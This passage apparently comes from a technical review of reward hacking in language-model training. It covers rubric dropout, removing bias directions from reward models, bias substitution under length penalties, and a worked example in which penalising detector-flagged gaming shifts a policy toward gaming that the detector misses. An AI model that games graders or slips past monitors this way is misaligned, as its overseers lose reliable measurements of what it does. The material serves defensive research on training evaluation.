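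Rubric Dropout, the method that Yang and colleagues propose, keeps the rubric as written but changes which criteria count. At each training step, a program removes a random fraction f of each rubric's criteria, always keeping at least three, and calculates the reward from the rest:

reward = Σ m·w·c / Σ m·w

As before, w is a criterion's weight and c is 1 if the judge marks it met. The new term, m, is 1 if the criterion stays in and 0 if it drops out. Within a step, all the answers to a prompt share the same selection of criteria, because the update compares them with each other. The next step uses a new selection, and evaluation always uses the full rubric. The judge already grades every criterion in one call, so the method needs no extra judge calls.

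The idea is that a template that satisfies one generic criterion earns nothing from it in the steps where that criterion is missing. This should hurt narrow tricks more than real improvements. Suppose two answers each lead their group's average by 1 point, one entirely on a single criterion and the other by 0.1 on each of ten. With f at one half, both leads average 0.5 points. But the variance is f(1 − f) times the sum of the squared leads on each criterion, so the standard deviation is 0.5 for the narrow lead and 0.16 for the broad one. The narrow lead disappears in half of all steps. Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition and don't claim to have established the mechanism.

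These are the reference judge's scores, in per cent, averaged over steps 400 to 600:

| Model size | Medical: no dropout | 30% | 50% | Science: no dropout | 30% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4 billion | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7 billion | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

The largest gains are 3 points on medical prompts (HealthBench-Hard) and 7 on science prompts (ResearchQA). The medical figure is shaky because it comes from the one dropout setting that Yang and colleagues ran twice, and the gain disappeared in the other run. The science gains at 8 billion parameters are more convincing because they are larger and appeared at both dropout rates.

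Dropout slows the decline but doesn't prevent it. In the largest science run, the reference score fell 21.5 points from its peak by step 600 without dropout and 16.4 points with half the criteria hidden. The peaks were close, at 67.5 and 69.8 in science and 31.2 and 31.5 in medicine. A developer who tracks the reference score and stops training at its peak would therefore gain much less from dropout than the table suggests.

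Yang and colleagues also tried other rates on medical prompts. The scores were 28.7 with 20% of the criteria hidden, 28.5 with 40% and 27.7 with 60%. They recommend hiding 30–50%. The dip at 40% suggests that some of these differences are due to chance, but a loss at 60% makes sense because the remaining criteria may no longer cover what a good answer needs.

Yang and colleagues also tested the opposite approach, POW3R, which gives more weight to the criteria on which a prompt's answers differ most, because those criteria carry the most information about which answer is better. It scored 27.0, below the unmodified rubric's 28.2, and the judge's overclaiming got slightly worse. They suspect that the criteria that best separate the answers are often the ones the policy is currently learning to game. The result comes from a single run of a simplified version of POW3R, so it is a reason to be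 cautious about such reweighting but not enough to reject it.

Near-duplicate criteria weaken dropout. If three criteria test the same thing and each is dropped with 50% probability, all three disappear together only 12.5% of the time. Block dropout groups criteria with similar wording and drops each group as a unit, so all three disappear together 50% of the time. It beat ordinary dropout by 0.8 to 2.8 points in all six comparisons. However, the 2.8-point gain came from a setting with repeated runs, and in the other pair of runs ordinary dropout scored 1.1 points higher.

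### Removing a direction from a reward model

A reward model has no criteria to edit, but it does have internal activity. Just before it produces a score, it represents the answer as a long list of numbers. Fein and colleagues look for a direction in that space that corresponds to a bias, then remove it:

1. Collect pairs of texts that differ in the feature, such as a long and a short correct answer to the same question.
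2. Average the reward model's final-layer activity over each set, subtract one average from the other, and scale the result to length 1. This is the direction p.
3. For every new answer, subtract the part of its activity h that lies along p.

h′ = h − α(p · h)p

The strength α is normally 1. For example, suppose the activity has two numbers instead of thousands, with h = (3, 4) and p = (1, 0), so the first number represents length. The corrected activity is (0, 4), and two answers that differ only in the first number now get the same score. This correction doesn't require retraining the reward model or knowing the shape of the bias.

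The method reduced both the old DeBERTa model's preference for long answers and the newer models' preference for short ones. When each reward model picked the best of 64 answers to a maths question, average accuracy rose from 62.1% to 62.8%. The method also helped with hedging. Before the correction, putting a phrase like "I'm not entirely sure" in front of the correct answer lowered the models' accuracy by 22.6% on average, and all of them preferred a wrong answer without a hedge to the same answer with one. A third bias, towards options in certain positions in a list, shrank significantly in three of the five models.

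Removing a direction can also remove something useful. In one test, Fein and colleagues measured how well a reward model's preference for the label "high confidence" correlated with its accuracy. At full strength, the correction raised that correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 in one model and lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 in another. The length correction lowered average accuracy on a general test set from 70.1% to 69.3%. Fein and colleagues count this as no significant harm, but their margin for harm was 5 points.

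The correction didn't remove two biases. One is agreement with the user. Even on questions they could answer correctly, the reward models preferred the user's wrong answer 24% to 63% of the time. The correction couldn't reduce this without side effects, such as less agreement with users who were right. The other is a preference for text that resembles the output of particular language models, which Fein and colleagues also consider too entangled with content to correct with a single direction. They didn't test headings or keywords, and they didn't train any policies against the corrected models.

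### When the bias moves somewhere else

That omission matters because of what happened when Lamparth and colleagues did train policies against a corrected reward. They took Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and a leading Skywork reward model and subtracted a length penalty from the score:

reward = reward model's score − λ · (tokens / 100)

They used three strengths, with λ at 0, 4 and 8, and ran each four times with different random seeds for 600 steps. The trivia questions required a written answer and a stated level of confidence:

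| | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Multiple-choice accuracy (MMLU) | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Trivia accuracy (TriviaQA) | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |

The penalty worked as intended and looked successful on length and multiple-choice accuracy, but the model became less accurate and more confident on trivia. Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution, meaning that suppressing one bias redirects the pressure of training onto another. Their explanation is that hedges add length, so a length penalty discourages them. Reward models like this one also already prefer answers without hedges.

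The harm is clearer than the explanation. Stated confidence exceeded accuracy by 0.24 without the penalty and by 0.43 with the strongest one. Lost accuracy accounts for 0.15 of that 0.19 increase, and higher confidence for only 0.04. A shift towards confidence doesn't obviously explain why the model got more answers wrong, and an overly strong penalty might have damaged it in some other way. The accuracy at λ = 8 is also uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0.29 to 0.52. Lamparth and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't measure whether the policy's reward had come to depend more on confidence, and that they tested one policy, one reward model and one dataset. They cite a similar case from another group, in which a policy trained with a length penalty refused too cautiously, but that group didn't compare its refusals with those of an unpenalised run.

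They also prove that no test on a fixed set of answers can rule this out, even if the evaluator knows the true quality of every answer in it. The proof uses a simple model in which the reward is the sum of length, one other surface feature and quality. Removing length from the reward changes the average of any other feature j in the trained policy's answers by

change in j = −cov(length, j) / β

where cov is the covariance in the starting model's answers and β is the strength of the brake on training. If the starting model's longer answers tend to be better, the repair lowers quality. If they tend to be worse, the same repair raises it. The test set is identical in both cases, so no score calculated from it can distinguish them. The formula also fits the trivia experiment. Hedged answers are longer and less confident, so the covariance between length and confidence is negative, and taking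 away the reward for length pushes confidence up.

This leads to six possible outcomes of a repair:

| True quality | Other surface features stay the same | Another surface feature changes |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Success | Success, with a new side effect |
| Stays the same | No effect | Substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

One weakness of the scheme is that it counts any change in another feature as substitution, even a welcome one. For example, a length penalty that also cut the number of headings without affecting quality would count as substitution. The direction of each change is therefore worth recording along with its size.

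Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published methods for reducing bias and found that none had been shown to improve a policy's answers without moving the bias to another feature. Five had lowered true quality in at least one setting. Another twelve had improved the policy's answers, but too few other features were measured to show that the bias hadn't moved. The remaining thirteen hadn't been tested for their effect on the quality of a policy's answers. Some of the methods may still work, but this evidence doesn't show which.

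### Why penalising flagged answers can backfire

If developers subtract points whenever a good detector flags an answer for gaming the grader, they also redirect training pressure towards whatever gaming the detector misses.

As a hypothetical example, suppose that 10% of a model's answers game the grader, each earning a bonus of 0.3, and that the detector flags 90% of them and deducts 0.5 from each one it flags. With β at 0.1, training towards the optimum multiplies the odds of an unflagged gaming answer relative to an honest one by e³, or about 20, and the odds of a flagged one by e⁻², or about 0.14.

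| | Honest answers | Gaming, flagged | Gaming, unflagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 90% | 9% | 1% |
| After training, no penalty | 31% | 62% | 7% |
| After training, with penalty | 81% | 1% | 18% |

The penalty cuts gaming from 69% of answers to 19%. But the detector now catches only about 6% of the gaming, so its dashboard shows almost none. Only withdrawing the bonus from flagged answers, with no further deduction, doesn't avoid this, because unflagged answers still keep theirs. Lamparth and colleagues cite a 2025 study of a related effect, covert re-encoding under a monitor.

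Using flagged answers as evidence about the grader is safer than penalizing them. If they show that the judge gives credit for criteria that are only partly met, splitting those criteria removes the reward for every such answer, including those the detector misses. The detector stays out of the reward, so it remains useful as a measurement. If a penalty is unavoidable, a second detector that works differently should be kept out of training, and people should read a random sample of unflagged answers with high scores.

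### Retesting after each repair

A repair is a new grader, so it needs the same diagnosis as the old one. Most of the following procedure comes from the recommendations of Lamparth and colleagues, combined with the checks from earlier sections:

1. Before looking at any results, write down the feature list, the evaluation prompts and the rule for stopping. The list should include features the repair doesn't target. Lamparth and colleagues suggest at least length, confidence and agreement with the user, and for a language model trained on rubrics it makes sense to add formatting, stock phrases and disclaimers.
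2. Repeat the controlled edits on the repaired grader, to confirm that the targeted feature no longer raises the score.
3. Train the same starting model against the old grader and the repaired one, for the same number of steps. If that costs too much, have each grader pick the best of many answers to the same prompts.
4. Run the whole checklist on both sets of answers, and have the reference judge grade them.
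5. Repeat the comparison with a starting model from a different family, because the same repair can help one model and harm another.

A repair can also change the spread of the grader's scores. If it halves the score differences between answers, the KL penalty becomes twice as strong relative to the reward. The policy will then change less, and any gaming will grow more slowly, even if the grader is just as biased as before. Comparing the standard deviation of the scores on a fixed set of answers before and after the repair shows whether the spread has changed.

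Small changes are bound to appear somewhere on a long checklist. Lamparth and colleagues count a change as real if it exceeds about two standard errors. They deliberately don't correct for the number of features, because they would rather have false alarms than miss a substitution. With ten independent features, the chance of at least one false alarm is then about 40%. When a feature moves, evaluators should therefore do a second run and look at the answers before they consider abandoning the repair.

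If quality has fallen, the next step is to test weaker versions of the repair, such as a quarter, half and three quarters of the length penalty. If one of these gives better answers than no repair, the original repair was too strong. If none does, the feature probably carried information about quality, and removing it, even partly, was a mistake.

Developers need to keep the reference judge out of the repair as well as the training. If they use its verdicts to choose the penalty or rewrite the criteria, they fit the grader to the judge's blind spots, and a good score from that judge becomes weaker evidence that the repair worked. Even careful developers do this gradually. When they try five repairs and pick the one the judge scores highest, they are partly selecting for that judge's blind spots. They should use a different judge, or a few hundred unused human comparisons, to decide whether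 to keep the repair.

A simple, reasonable stopping rule is to end the run when the reference score has been more than two standard errors below its best smoothed value at two evaluations in a row, then return to the checkpoint where it was highest. A second rule should cover the features on the checklist, such as stopping to read answers whenever any of them has doubled since the start. Developers need to set both rules before the run, because by the time the training and reference scores diverge, the training score will be at its highest and they will be strongly tempted to continue.
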